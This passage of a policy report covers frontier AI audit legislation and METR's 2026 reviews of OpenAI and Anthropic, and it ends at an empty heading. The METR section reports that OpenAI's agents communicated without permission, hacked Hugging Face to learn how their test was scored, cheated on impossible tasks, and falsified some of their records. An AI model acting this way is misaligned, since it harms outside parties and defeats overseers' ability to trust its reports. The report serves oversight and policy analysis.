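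By July 2026, Ohio also had an IVO proposal and Connecticut had a pilot program. TechNet warned that states could end up with conflicting ideas of best practice. The risk is small while assessments are voluntary, because a developer can ignore a standard it finds unworkable. It would grow if several states made licenses compulsory, since an evaluator might then need separate approval in each state to do the same work. SB 813 directs California's agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept reports prepared for substantially similar requirements, but it cannot make other states do the same. A draft bill in Congress would instead have a federal body license IVOs nationwide.

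## Audit proposals in the US Congress

Two related proposals from 2026 would require outside checks of frontier AI developers under federal law. In June, two members of the House of Representatives released a discussion draft that would have required every large developer to hire a federally licensed IVO. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which splits the work into an annual compliance audit and a more demanding assessment for the largest companies only. Both proposals go further than the Illinois audit, because an IVO would have to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. Both would also stop states from enforcing some of their own rules.

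### The June discussion draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft on June 4. It also covered education, jobs and cybersecurity. Its rules on frontier models would not have applied to most companies that only use AI, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) used the same revenue threshold as California and Illinois, $500 million a year. It would have required each large developer to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would have issued the licenses. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years.

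The IVO would have checked whether the developer complied with the law and whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also distinguishes these two jobs. In the earlier pathogen example, an Illinois auditor can report full compliance because the company ran the test it had promised. An IVO would also have had to consider whether a test without a search tool was good enough.

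The draft defined risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose analysts expect a model to bring $100 billion in benefits over a year and estimate a 1 percent chance that it causes a $5 trillion catastrophe in that year. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. If they estimated the chance at 3 percent, the expected loss would be $150 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to tell 1 percent from 3 percent, so the result would depend heavily on the IVO's judgment. The definition also allows a very useful model to be more dangerous than a less useful one.

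#### Licenses, access and reports

To get a license, an applicant would have had to submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe and verify corrective action, and how it would keep up with the technology. The director would have had to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assessed reached acceptable levels of mitigation. No existing test can ensure that, so a strict director might have licensed nobody. The draft also set no deadline for the licensing rules, although developers would have had only a year to hire an IVO.

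Its access rules were better than those in the state laws. On request, developers would have had to give IVOs timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary. Developers could have imposed only security and confidentiality rules that were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have had to describe any material limit on its access.

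The report would have gone to the director and to any state attorney general who opted in. The public would have seen only periodic summaries of the combined findings, because the draft did not require anyone to publish individual reports and exempted them from federal public records law.

Most of the draft's frontier provisions, including the audits, would have expired three years after enactment. Because the first audits would have been due up to a year after enactment, auditing might have lasted only about two years.

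### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of the draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, but sorts developers into three tiers by their own and their affiliates' revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

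| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and ongoing IVO assessment |

"Large frontier developer" therefore has a different meaning here than in the state laws. A company that earns $30 million a year and spends $2 billion a year on AI is too small for an Illinois audit but would need a federal one. A company that earns $600 million a year and spends $300 million a year on AI needs an Illinois audit but would not need a federal one, because its three-year spending is $900 million.

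*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the spending test because it covers labs with modest revenue and very large budgets. However, a lab must also meet the revenue test, so one with no product and almost no income would stay in the lowest tier. New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would cover such a lab.

The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must consider efficiency gains when setting them. But if those gains allowed a company to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to it.

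### The annual compliance audit

The audit clause closely follows the Illinois Act, including its rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, its seven-part report, and its 30-day deadline for publishing a summary and a redacted copy. Unlike an IVO, the auditor needs no license.

The federal audit would be narrower than the Illinois one because it would cover only whether the developer followed its own framework. An Illinois auditor must also check whether the developer made false public statements and whether its redactions were lawful. But the federal auditor could interview staff and examine systems, which the Illinois Act does not mention.

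Federal officials would probably see more of the audit report than Illinois officials can. One paragraph of the bill gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General only a redacted copy on request. But the bill's general rule on redactions, which covers the audit report, requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The drafters should reconcile the two provisions.

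A bigger improvement on Illinois is that the developer would not be completely free to write its own test. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If these required companies to test models with the tools that users will have, the company in the pathogen example would have to promise a test with a search tool, and the auditor could check that the company ran it.

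Under the bill, the auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework met these minimum requirements. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements, but the section of the bill that imposes the framework duty and the penalties for breaking it does not mention those requirements. A developer could argue that a framework below the minimum carries no penalty, though Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill.

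### The IVO assessment

Very large developers would also need an IVO to assess whether their precautions are adequate. The bill keeps the draft's comparison of benefits and risks, its main licensing tests and most of its access rules. Its main changes to the IVO system are these:

| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an IVO | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Very large developers |
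| What the IVO checks | Compliance and adequacy | Adequacy |
| Who issues licenses | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| When developers must have an IVO | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first license for an IVO with capacity, or 90 days after qualifying, if later |
| What the public sees | Combined findings | A summary and redacted copy of each regular report |
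| Where the IVO reports imminent danger | To the Attorney General within 7 days | To the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

The IVO would not have to test the model itself. But its licensed plan must name the benchmarks and methods it will use, and judging whether safeguards work would be hard without trying to get around them. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract part of the work to specialists, such as a team of biologists, while remaining responsible for the result. In this respect, the IVO resembles the lead auditor that Brundage and colleagues propose. Of the American audit texts covered so far, this bill comes closest to requiring external evaluation.

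The assessment must include risks from models the developer uses only internally. The IVO must report at least every six months and can report more often. If new information shows that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. For example, an IVO that had approved a model's biological safeguards would have to reconsider if the developer later gave the model a search tool. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for instance after a serious safety incident.

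The bill gives IVOs a better incentive to report problems than the draft did. The draft would have required the director to revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, even if the IVO had warned the developer. Under the bill, the IVO keeps its license if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, so hiding a problem to please a client would put its license at risk.

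It is unclear who could meet the requirement to be independent of the whole AI industry. The developer retains the IVO and presumably pays it, so a strict reading could disqualify any IVO that has a client. The Under Secretary's conflict-of-interest rules would have to allow some payments from developers and set how much an IVO may receive.

### What follows from a bad assessment

Suppose an IVO reports on March 1 that a company's filter for biological questions is too weak, and recommends a better one. The Under Secretary and the company receive the report at the same time, so the company cannot ask for changes to the final version before the government sees it. The company has until March 15 to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether this is enough. By March 31, the company must send the Under Secretary the main findings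 and the IVO's opinion. By the same date, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report, but it need not publish the opinion.

This order makes more sense than the draft's, in which the IVO would have judged the company's response before the company had to give it a written account of what it had done. The bill also lets the Under Secretary review redactions if the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks they are excessive.

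But the company could reply that it intends to do nothing. The bill penalizes very large developers for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, failing to report or making material misrepresentations in their responses. It does not clearly penalize them for having inadequate safeguards or rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs, so it may refer to failures by IVOs rather than developers.

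If the danger is imminent, the IVO must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the Secretary makes a new finding. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to 10 years in prison. These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

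A company whose safeguards are inadequate but whose model poses no imminent danger falls between these two cases. It would face bad publicity and closer attention from the Under Secretary, but probably no order to improve. Congress could close this gap by requiring companies either to adopt an IVO's recommendations or to show the Under Secretary that another measure works equally well.

The federal penalties for avoiding the process are much higher than the states'. Both the draft and the bill set a maximum of $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A developer that went 100 days without a required audit could owe up to $100 million, while the Illinois maximum for a first missed audit is $1 million. IAPP's *A view from DC* makes a similar comparison between the draft and the state laws. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue for the federal penalties,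 although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

### What would happen to state audits

The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act's bar would cover fewer subjects but be permanent. States could not adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting.

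The word "new" could cause a long dispute. It might mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, which would leave the existing Illinois audit in force, or it might mean any obligation beyond the federal ones. The sponsors' summary supports the broader reading, as it describes the clause as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But courts would start with the text, and a company and a state could both make a reasonable case from it. If the Illinois Act survived, its substitution rule might still let companies do a federal audit instead.

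New York's S10373 and RAISE Act 2.0 would be at greater risk, because neither is law yet and both would require developers to undergo outside checks. California's two auditor laws would probably survive largely intact, since they regulate auditors and do not require developers to hire them. However, registered auditors would have less work if California could no longer enforce SB 53.

The start dates would also leave a gap before the federal duties begin. If Congress enacted the same text on March 1, 2027, and courts read the bar broadly, states would lose their powers immediately. Large developers would not need a federal framework or a compliance auditor until March 1, 2028, two months after the Illinois audit duty is due to begin. The licensing rules would be due in late August 2027. If the first IVO received its license on January 1, 2028, very large developers would have until January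 1, 2029, to retain an IVO. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

For some companies, a federal audit would never replace the state audit. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would be exempt from the federal audit, and Illinois might no longer be able to require its own.

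### Objections to the two proposals

Several critics of the draft focused on preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this objection. It leaves more subjects to the states, but it would restrict them more on audits, because they would not regain their powers after three years as they would under the draft.

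Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth, head of the Tech Oversight Project, who said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". For audits, that also fairly describes the FRONTIER Act, under which a state could not require outside testing of models before release. Her claim that the draft would trade away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection was too broad, because the draft preserved general laws and laws about what happens once a model is on the market. The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harmful uses of AI, and most consumer and civil rights laws. The same article reports that the draft would not override state laws such as the Illinois Act, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on enforcing state laws on model development.

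Others thought the draft did too little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group made this complaint, and the House Democrats' AI commission also called the draft inadequate. The FRONTIER Act is stronger in some respects, since it adds the emergency orders and shortens the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

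Supporters and skeptics of IVOs also disagree about whether private organizations are ready for the job. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King argues that licensing these organizations is better than writing detailed technical standards into law, because methods can then change with the technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it at first and gradually hand it over to approved private assessors.

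King is right that fixed standards would become outdated, but ARI has found a weakness in the plan. The FRONTIER Act is fairer than the draft because it does not make companies hire an IVO before one is available. But if the Under Secretary licensed no IVOs, very large developers would never need an adequacy assessment, and states might be unable to require one instead. Temporarily requiring the Commerce Department to assess these developers itself would solve the problem, provided that Congress paid for the staff.

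Companies might also gain control over the organizations that assess them. The bill would require IVOs to disclose their funding and check their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs are independent and whether there are enough of them. But the bill would not expressly stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a lenient one, so the Under Secretary would need to restrict such changes. Fathom, which developed the IVO model and supports the bill, says it takes no donations from corporations. It may still have an interest of its own, since it has hoped to become a designated verifier in California.

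Cost is a weak objection to either check. A company at the bottom of the large tier spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI. Brundage and colleagues give a rough figure of $1 million for an audit with moderate assurance, which would add about 0.3 percent to that spending. A very large developer spends at least ten times as much, so two assessments a year at $5 million each would also be only about 0.3 percent of its AI budget.

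### Progress in the House

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no further action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and the committees will have to start over.

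## METR's 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

The evaluator METR carried out two unusually deep reviews of AI companies in the second half of 2026. One examined an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company, and the other how fast Anthropic's models are improving. No law required either review, so METR had to agree the terms of each with the company. Neither was a compliance audit, and both relied mainly on the companies' own records.

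### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company asked METR to investigate, according to Fortune (2026). Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about the attack, and calls giving outsiders access a further voluntary step.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR, and the third was from Redwood Research, on contract with METR. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for inquiries of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether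 the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior.

The agreement left out three other topics that METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, but its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. METR therefore could not tell the public how likely another attack was, although it could explain this one in detail.

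The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI. For most of the inquiry, it had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team pointed out gaps in the data in its early drafts, and OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in all. By the end, OpenAI had supplied about 1,300 unredacted transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. With the extra material, the team corrected at least one mistake. Until the third visit, it had thought a recurring word in the messages meant a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

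The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were in contact during the period, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of the internal model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The test contributed to the attack. Its designers estimate that 30–40 percent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and they recognized that the attack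 was outside their assigned tasks. The team also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, but only on a small scale and in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says this assessment informed the company's own analysis. But the outside team did not see the report before publication or check its claims.

### $400,000 in free credits

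METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this amount would pay for an entire limited-assurance audit. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

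The credits were a weak financial inducement. METR could not pay salaries with them, and they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price. METR's bigger problem was that it could not do the work without OpenAI. OpenAI controlled how quickly the team could process the transcripts, and by the third visit it had raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR's dependence on AI companies extends beyond this inquiry. It states on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering.

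Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis created another difficulty, because the model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They noticed no deliberate lies but doubted they would have detected any. They also said the inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI, which is surely right given the amount of material.

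OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed the team to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report, so the team paraphrased others. The team says the report notes any other redaction that was important to the conclusions.

More seriously, METR's team says in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgment during drafting, editing and discussions about redaction. The team stands by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing the influence, but readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher if it had not needed companies' goodwill.

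### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's terms at Anthropic changed during 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, says Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

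The larger assessment was already under way by then. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR again took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyze data. Anthropic supplied information including training metrics, figures on computing power, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models.

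Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations that METR gave for this lower figure: Anthropic's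 earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give these polls little weight, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

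#### The redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

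This is much better than silent redaction because readers know where the gaps are, but they still cannot check whether METR weighed the missing evidence sensibly. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Press reports then simplified the finding further. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says in its summary that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting this to well-specified tasks.

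#### The criticism of the August risk report

METR also used its access to check Anthropic's public statements. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup at just below two, and said that this was more likely too high than too low but that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

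METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. It is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

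In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. This is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings about a company that gives it access.

A compliance auditor checking for false statements could reasonably have missed the problem in the August report, because "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with a central estimate just below two. METR more usefully asked whether the public wording conveyed what the company privately believed.

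### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

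The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have wanted staff to talk to METR and still objected to how Korbak did it. A company is entitled to protect secrets from an outside evaluator if it has agreed limits on what the evaluator may see. But METR learned a great deal from conversations with staff at both companies, and employees who think a misjudged message could get them fired will probably volunteer less. Their caution could weaken an evaluation even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

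### What a statute could change

A legislature could remove several of these problems by replacing negotiated terms with legal rights. After a serious incident, the investigator could choose the questions and the dates, and demand records the company would rather withhold. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A legal right of access would answer that objection and ease the worry in the OpenAI report's footnote, since a company could not respond to a harsh report by keeping investigators out next time. But if the company still chose the investigator, it could pick a more lenient one.

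A law could also address redaction by sending the full report to a regulator and letting the regulator reject excessive redactions. Anthropic has a good reason to hide details that would help its competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to a public official who must keep them secret. Mowshowitz suggests that, without such a law, Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

METR charged no fees, so a rule on payment would have to cover other kinds of support too. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, yet a team that uses the company's equipment and tokens depends on it to some extent. Legislators could require evaluators to disclose free credits, or have a common fund pay for their computing. Personal ties are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company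 employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

A law could protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions through an agreed channel. Such a law might not have protected the three OpenAI researchers, since employers could presumably still punish staff who really did mishandle secrets. But clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would make it easier to tell who was right.

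Timing is a harder problem. A statute can set a minimum number of days for a review, but the findings of a longer review are older by the time they are published. METR published its view of Anthropic's July models in November, and by its own estimate the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A quick inquiry can end before the facts are settled. OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face attack while METR was on site, so the company's understanding of it kept changing.

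Reviews would also remain expensive even if a law decided who pays for them. The Anthropic assessment took the equivalent of more than six months of one person's work, and it covered only one kind of risk at one company. Covering every major risk at every large developer in similar depth would take far more evaluators, and Gyges already considers METR understaffed for its role at Anthropic.

Legislators also cannot create expertise by requiring it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough for an outsider to verify. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, likewise says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR got more access at Anthropic than it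 had expected, but researchers at both organizations were still very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

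## Evidence from audit laws in other fields

The Illinois audit duty does not begin until 2028, so nobody can yet study how a mandatory audit of a frontier developer works. But researchers have studied audits of hiring software in New York City, large online platforms in the EU, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The New York and EU laws have produced many audit reports, but these contain less information about the companies than legislators probably hoped. In Gujarat, an experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, and the auditors became much more honest.

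### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless someone has audited it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

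Local Law 144 requires the auditor to be independent, which means an expert with no financial interest in the employer or the audit's result, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not ban tools that fall below it.

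Although this formula is simple, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers lease these tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data.

#### What the missing reports mean

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

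The students found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers, but the other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one of them would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Finding 18 reports is consistent with full compliance if only 18 employers used covered tools, but if 180 did, 90 percent of them failed to post an audit.

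The study calls this problem "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders had no way to check these claims.

The reports that employers did publish are probably not typical either. Only nine of the 386 ratios in them were below 0.8. But people in the audit industry interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Employers have a good reason not to publish, because a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a bad ratio in a lawsuit. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year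 for a single continuing violation. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 44 public reports, covering 116 audits.

The law has had some effect. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. But the published reports don't show whether hiring has become fairer.

#### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a review published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the department's complaint handling and the accuracy of its compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it looked at. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17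 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group, AI Audits USA reports.

These were only potential violations, since a missing report does not prove that an employer used a covered tool. But the difference between one and 17 suggests the department missed evidence it could have found. A summary of the review reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. It had relied on complaints, but applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know about. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

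#### Coverage is easier to establish for frontier developers

The frontier laws should mostly avoid the coverage problem. Thresholds for computing power and revenue leave a company less room for interpretation than a test of how much weight a manager gives to a score. Large frontier developers are also few, and most are well known. From 2027, Illinois will require each of them to file a disclosure statement, so the state will have a list to compare with the published audits. A company could still dispute whether a training run had passed the computing threshold, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

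The EU Code of Practice is closer to the New York law in this respect, because a company initially decides whether its model is exempt from outside testing, and the public may not learn of that decision. For both hiring tools and AI models, anyone who claims an exemption should have to say so publicly and explain why.

New York's experience with unpublished audits is more worrying for Illinois, because a developer that expects a bad report might also prefer to risk the fine. But there are so few developers that the public would notice a missing report. The published reports will be harder to compare than New York's, since no single ratio measures how well a developer has managed catastrophic risk.

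### The EU's audits of very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services and sets its strictest rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each of these must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers many duties, from handling complaints to assessing "systemic risks" such as threats to public health or civic debate.

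The text of Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires the auditor to have proven expertise and no conflicts of interest. It also sets three specific tests of independence:

- The auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- The auditor may not audit the same company for more than 10 years in a row.
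- The fee may not depend on the result.

The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements. The company then has a month to explain how it will make them or justify not doing so.

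#### Results of the first rounds

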